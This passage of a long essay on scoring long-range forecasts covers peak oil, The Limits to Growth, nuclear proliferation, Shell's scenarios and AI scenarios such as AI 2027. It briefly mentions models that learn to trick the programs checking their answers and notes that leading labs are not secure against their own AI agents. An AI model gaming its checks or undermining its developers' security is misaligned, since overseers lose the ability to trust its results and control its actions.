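where P is yearly output, Q is the oil already produced, U is all the oil that companies will ever recover, and r is the early growth rate. Output is highest when half the oil is gone (Q = U/2). With 150 billion barrels of recoverable oil, Hubbert put the peak at about 1965. With 200 billion, it came around 1970, so a third more oil bought only five more years.

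U.S. oil production did peak in 1970, about 17% above Hubbert's curve, and by 2008 it had fallen by almost half. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record. U, the total amount of recoverable oil in Hubbert's model, depended on what companies could extract at a profit, and high oil prices and better technology raised it.

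The limit on conventional oil held for almost four decades, long enough to be a sound basis for many decisions. Shell's planners were right to rely on the peak in American production in 1972, when they predicted that imports would rise over the following decade, but someone who relied on it in 2005 to plan for 2020 would have been badly wrong.

### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows and her colleagues wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term problems. They used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its "standard run", which assumed no major policy changes, growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth.

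The book also calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing:

T = ln(rs + 1)/r,

where s is the number of years they would last at current consumption and r is the growth rate. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%, so T was 20 years. Five times as much oil would have lasted only 50 years.

The 20-year figure was calculated from stated assumptions about consumption growth and reserves, though critics later treated it as a failed prediction that oil would run out in 1992. Neither assumption held. High prices after 1973 slowed the growth in consumption, while exploration and better technology added to reserves. If consumption grows by 1.2% a year, roughly the average since 1973, five times the 1972 reserves would last 88 years. Berkeley Lab describes a review of major US energy forecasts since the 1960s, which found that many had similarly overestimated how much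 energy the country would use in 2000 because forecasters underrated surprises.

The main scenarios have done better than the oil calculation, but they stay close together until about the 2020s, so data up to then cannot show which is right. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the more optimistic runs he checked. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that two other runs matched best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Mullins scored the book as right on two forecasts out of three, which is far too small a sample to judge its accuracy.

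### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 1975 six had tested one, and in 2025 nine had them. The technical limit weakened as he feared, and many more industrial countries became able to build a bomb, but political limits kept most of them from doing so. Most governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States promised to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons, and exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment. Some governments also decided that the weapons were not worth having. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built.

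Counting the countries able to build a nuclear bomb did not show how many intended to build one. Kennedy's warning that nuclear weapons would spread may also have helped prevent that spread, because the same fear led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody can say how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty.

Later forecasters did better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether various borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. The last column shows the score from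 using the share of events that happened as the probability for every question.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| Changes of border | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Both groups beat the constant forecast, even though it was based on how often the events actually happened, which neither group could know in advance. Specialists did clearly better than the other group on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. One possible reason is that building a bomb takes years of work at large sites, which specialists can follow, while one decision to go to war may move a border.

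The evidence is thin because only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists and only India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) became nuclear powers. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, compared forecasts for pairs of countries in which one became a nuclear power within 25 years and the other did not. Specialists rated the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time, and other forecasters 89%. The follow-up suggests that the questions were probably fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

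### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for the American government, began publishing its *Global Trends* reports in 1997 and later issued one about every four years. Their accuracy is hard to score. Mullins could check only one long-term forecast from the 2000 edition, which looked ahead to 2015, and that forecast was wrong.

The December 2012 edition made forecasts for 2030. The Washington Times (2012) reported that these included the United States no longer being the only superpower, cyber warfare being a major threat and cars driving themselves. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Cyber warfare is certainly a threat, but it is hard to imagine what would have proved that forecast wrong. The report also forecast eye implants for night vision, which look very unlikely by 2030.

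It also forecast that Islamist terrorism would mostly end by 2030. Eighteen months later, the Islamic State group proclaimed a caliphate in parts of Iraq and Syria. The forecast may still prove right for 2030, but a government that had cut its counter-terrorism work in 2013 would have regretted it. The council's 2004 edition had included a scenario called "A New Caliphate", so the series had covered the possibility, but officials who read only the newest edition would have had less reason to prepare for it.

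The 2021 edition looked ahead to 2040. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the reports, and accused it of pursuing a political agenda in its draft of the next edition. Closing the group makes it less likely that anyone in government will check the forecasts in earlier editions. Few organisations review their old forecasts. Muehlhauser knew of no high-profile long-range study whose own authors or funders had done so, though Japan's surveys are an exception.

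### Shell after 1973

Shell credits its later scenarios with helping it anticipate the oil shock of 1979 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. It also says a review published in late 2010 identified conditions that made the Arab Spring more likely, such as unemployment and a young population. Those conditions had existed for years, and they also existed in many countries that had no revolution, so they were little help in predicting where or when one would occur.

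Jefferson, Shell's former chief economist, is less impressed by the record. The scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, but only in passing, which did not give managers a scenario in which to test their plans. The Shah of Iran fell early the next year. Jefferson says he had expected the Shah's overthrow since 1976, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. He also says Wack and Newland prepared too late for the fall in oil prices that followed.

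In November 1979 Jefferson wrote a scenario for Shell's European organisation, called "Hard Times", in which oil prices rose sharply and then fell. He used it in 1981 to argue against expanding refineries, and prices collapsed at the end of 1985. Jefferson gave this account some forty years later, and in it he praises his own work and criticises his colleagues', but the dates of the scenario books support much of what he says.

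The planners misjudged nuclear power for longer. In January 1976 they expected it to supply almost half of electricity by 1990, though they added a "nuclear disappointment" case. In 1990 it supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity. By June 1978 they had concluded that nuclear power could not expand rapidly because power stations took too long to build. They should have reached this conclusion sooner by applying Wack's idea of predetermined elements, and Jefferson says some people saw the problem in 1971.

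They were better on solar power. In 1977 they thought it would have no major effect before the first decades of the next century. In a scenario from 1992, solar and other renewable power was cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020, as it turned out to be. One of their two 1998 scenarios also matched what happened to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the European Union ratified and the United States did not. But the treaty worked in the other scenario, so one of the two was almost certain to be right.

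In 2008 Shell published two scenarios for energy up to 2050, "Scramble" and "Blueprints", alongside three "hard truths", including that energy supply would struggle to keep up with demand. Over the next ten years, American oil production more than doubled, and the world price fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to about $30 in early 2016. The two scenarios differed in how governments responded to scarce energy, so comparing them would not have shown a manager how Shell's investments would do if oil became plentiful.

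## Accuracy: how AI scenarios written since 2021 have fared

Several AI scenarios are easier to score than most old forecasts because they include dates and figures. In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a fictional history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote the events of 2022 first, then wrote each later year taking the earlier ones as given. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

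Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *AI 2027*, a story that starts in mid-2025 and reaches superhuman AI in 2027. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for accuracy, so their story is closer to a forecast than most scenarios are. But although they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, their median dates were somewhat later.

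*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios as dated stories with two endings each. The stories are also online in the Centre's *The future of AI*. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate with capable agents. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after safety scares. The scenarios are alternatives, so most of them must turn out wrong. The 2023 scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science describe 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

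### Capability, money and compute

In the tables below, "early" means an event happened before the date in the scenario, and "late" means it had not happened by then.

| Work | Claim | Date in the scenario | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | The chip shortage eases. | 2024 | Wrong | New factories ran late and the shortage got worse, especially for memory. |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Developers make models work for longer instead of making them bigger. | 2025 | Right | They trained models to reason at length and use tools. |
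| *What 2026 looks like* | AI assistants do serious economic tasks. | 2026 | Right | Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. |
| *AI 2027* | The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. | Mid-2025 | Late | The best score was 74.5% in mid-2025 and 81% at the end of the year. |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company earns $18 billion a year. | Late 2025 | Right | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. |
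| *AI 2027* | The leading company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. | Late 2025 | Probably late | Kokotajlo's group guessed in February 2026 that no training run had been much larger than GPT-4.5's, a year earlier. |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals. | Late 2025 | Wrong | The top American companies were within two months of each other. |
| CFG, Plateau | Coding agents are routine in software teams. | Mid-2026 | Right | One such agent, Claude Code, was already earning over $500 million a year in September 2025. |
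| CFG, Plateau | Shortages of data and investment have stalled progress. | Late 2026 | Wrong | METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. |
| CFG, Big AI | AI agents speed up AI research by 50%. | Early 2026 | Probably late | METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 70%, but only by October. |

Kokotajlo predicted the technology well mainly by asking what developers could do next with what they already had. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that developers with a program that predicted text could train it to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself before answering, then to share work among several copies. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. He was also roughly right that by 2023 companies would spend more than $100 million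 on training a model and earn it back within about a year.

He was less accurate about how developers would build AI assistants. He thought they would train language models on games, starting in 2025 with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, though against people who didn't know it was a machine. But developers later built assistants by training models on problems in maths, coding and web research. A company that had prepared to build assistants by collecting game data would have chosen the wrong training method.

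### The plateau that did not come in 2026

In CFG's Plateau scenario, the models of 2026 still fail at basic reasoning, and progress slows further by the end of the year. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). METR's estimate shows that progress in software was also fast.

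One part of Plateau has held up better. In that scenario, models are good at maths and coding, where a program can check the answer, but these skills carry over poorly to other work, and the models often learn to trick the checking program. A computer-checked proof fits this part of the scenario. Much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead, who works with Kokotajlo, writes that models' poor judgement and imperfect alignment have already limited how much they speed up coding.

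CFG never claimed that Plateau would happen, and planners were right to prepare for it in 2025. In December 2026, they can drop the version in which progress stalls that year. Progress could still slow later, or AI could keep improving mainly at work that a computer can check.

### Governments, rivals and voters

| Work | Claim | Date in the scenario | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. | 2024 | Early | The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. |
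| *What 2026 looks like* | Kamala Harris wins the American presidential election. | 2024 | Wrong | Donald Trump won. |
| *What 2026 looks like* | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into four political territories. | 2026 | Wrong | Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this". |
| *AI 2027* | The Chinese government brings its companies' AI projects together. | Mid-2026 | Wrong so far | Kokotajlo's group had seen no sign of it by August 2026. |
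| *AI 2027* | The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. | Mid-2026 | Roughly right | One index of general ability showed a gap of about four months. |
| CFG, Diplomacy | Alarm over an American model leads to a pause in AI development. | 2026 | Wrong so far | Kokotajlo's group was still calling for an industry-wide pause in November. |
| CFG, Big AI | Chinese companies are more than a year behind. | Early 2027 | Not yet due, probably wrong | Open-weight models, of which the best are Chinese, were about three months behind in December 2026. |
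| CFG, Big AI | Washington restricts the most capable open-weight models. | 2027 | Not yet due | In June 2026 it restricted two closed models instead. |

Of the ten claims about technology and business, four were right, three came true late and three were wrong. Of the six claims about politics and rivalry whose dates have passed, four were wrong. The totals depend on which claims are chosen, but the difference between the two groups is consistent with the record of older forecasts, which were most accurate when there was a trend to extend.

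CFG came closest to foreseeing state control over model releases. In one ending of Big AI, called Silicon Blackmail, an American president issues an order in 2027 that in effect stops cloud companies from training large open-weight models, even abroad. The resulting dispute leads American AI companies to suspend their services in the European Union. The real order came a year earlier and restricted closed models. But a European ministry that had tested its plans against Silicon Blackmail would have asked the right question, which was how to manage without American AI.

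In *What 2026 looks like*, propaganda and polarisation leave Western governments barely able to act. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected in *AI 2027* that the main government action of mid-2026 would come from Beijing.

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted the speed of Chinese followers more accurately than CFG's Big AI did. Chinese models lag further behind on tests with private questions, so Kokotajlo and colleagues may have been closer to the truth than the four-month figure suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) also underestimated the followers. A scorecard posted in the discussion of *How did Leo do?*, an outside review of Aschenbrenner's scenario, marks three of the scenario's claims as on track and two as open. It marks the claim that open models would fade as wrong, because DeepSeek and Qwen were only three to six months behind.

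Neither Plateau nor Big AI includes American towns voting against data centres. In Plateau, people worry about AI's energy use and a trade war makes American data centres more expensive, while in Big AI, Europe has trouble with permits. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, did forecast in 2025 that opposition to American data centres would become a political issue. Its editors marked the forecast partly right because they had also predicted an effect on the 2026 elections. If November's local votes count, the forecast may deserve a better mark.

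Kokotajlo's group also expected public concern about AI to rise faster. It calls this its biggest error because the survey it chose as a measure showed no increase. It still thinks the public pays more attention to AI than a year ago, and the local votes support that view. People may object to a data centre near their home without naming AI as a national priority.

### Which limits have held

Scarce training data has not stopped progress so far. In both the Plateau and Big AI scenarios, developers use up the good text on the internet. In Plateau this leaves them stuck, but in Big AI they offer discounts to customers who share data on their use of AI agents. A planner who treated scarce text as a firm limit would have missed such substitutes. Eli Lifland, another member of Kokotajlo's group, thinks a shortage of data may still slow progress a little where artificial data is hard to rely on.

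Investment has not dried up either. Plateau projected that geopolitical tension and disappointing products would scare investors away. Tension persisted, but AI companies' revenue grew fast enough to keep investors interested, and Anthropic could finance tens of billions of dollars of computing with debt.

The chip shortage lasted longer than Kokotajlo expected. He thought new factories would end it in 2024, partly because AI would help design chips, and that a boom in AI products would cause another shortage in 2026. When Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take, Kokotajlo replied that he had, if anything, underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there were already billions. This reply did not address physical projects, because people can start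 using a chatbot without waiting for a factory in their country.

China's shortage of advanced chips also persisted, as Big AI assumed. But the paper wrongly inferred that Chinese companies would fall more than a year behind. Planners should test such an inference separately from the limit itself.

Companies' security has improved more slowly than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. In their scenario, the leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that level of security, because neither is secure against its own AI agents.

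### How fast reality is moving compared with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, regularly grades its scenario *AI 2027* by measuring the pace of progress, where 100% means that events are on schedule. For example, the leading company in the scenario reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication. Dividing two by six gives a pace of about 33%.

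AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, the group averaged within categories first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes most of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

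In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. It had also dropped the predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which had been well behind schedule, and late-2025 compute. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in what it measured.

How much AI speeds up AI research is the hardest part of the scenario to score, and it matters most because the rest of the story depends on it. In February this was the slowest measure, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, one of the scenario's authors explained in a reply to the blog Second Thoughts. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario projected for five months later. METR's range was wide, so that five-month lead could be much larger or disappear.

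Outsiders have reached broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, so events had moved at about 80% of the predicted pace since publication. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) marked 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody could test yet, the share is 61%. Only 14 of the 53, or 26%, were confirmed, so the score depends heavily on whether predictions rated ahead or on track are counted.

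### How forecasters did

Forecasters who answered specific questions about 2025 made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by AI Digest. On average, respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Kokotajlo and colleagues' story underestimated the leading company's revenue by only 10%, so it was more accurate than the survey on revenue, though the two questions differed slightly.

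The State of AI Report has the longest record. Its editors made 69 yearly forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and, grading themselves, count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Their success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right forecasts. Of the latest ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong, whereas 53% of the earlier forecasts were fully right. Ten forecasts are too few to show that AI has become harder to predict, and the many partial marks suggest that several forecasts combined two claims.

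Forecasts for later years cannot be scored yet, but their revisions can be examined. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters raised its estimates of AI's impact by 2040. People who have used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If the panel keeps revising upwards, its earlier estimates were probably too cautious, but a single revision does not establish this.

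Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast in November. After METR's report implied a speedup of that size, Lifland and colleagues concluded that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

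Changing a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but if METR is right, the group's model had been badly wrong only three months earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people and the views of many sceptics. Those who moved their dates forward were largely responding to the same report about one company, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

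### Successful scenarios are easier to remember

People still discuss Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* largely because so much of it came true. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists errors. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories and invited other people to write their own. If twenty people had done so, each with a 5% chance of matching his accuracy, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers would probably hear about that person and forget the other nineteen.

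Kokotajlo anticipated part of this problem by asking later critics of the essay to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair challenge to a rival forecaster, but it doesn't show how many equally detailed stories failed.

*AI 2027* is a better test of his judgement because many people knew about it before its predictions could be checked. Its good record so far is evidence that the first success was not just luck. However, both stories predicted fast progress in AI. If progress had been slow, most of their technological claims would have failed together, so the ones that came true don't count as many independent successes.

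The claims that can be checked so far were also the easier ones to get right. Kokotajlo's group concedes that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the group published the scenario. Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should change people's confidence in his later work by an amount that is "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer story extends fewer years into the future but contains more technological changes, including AI that rapidly improves itself.

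Of the four works, only *What 2026 looks like* has a published story whose last year has arrived. CFG's stories run to 2029 or later. The most consequential events in *AI 2027* take place in 2027, and a delay of a year or two would be consistent with its authors' median dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, but a single outcome will not show whether they judged the odds well.
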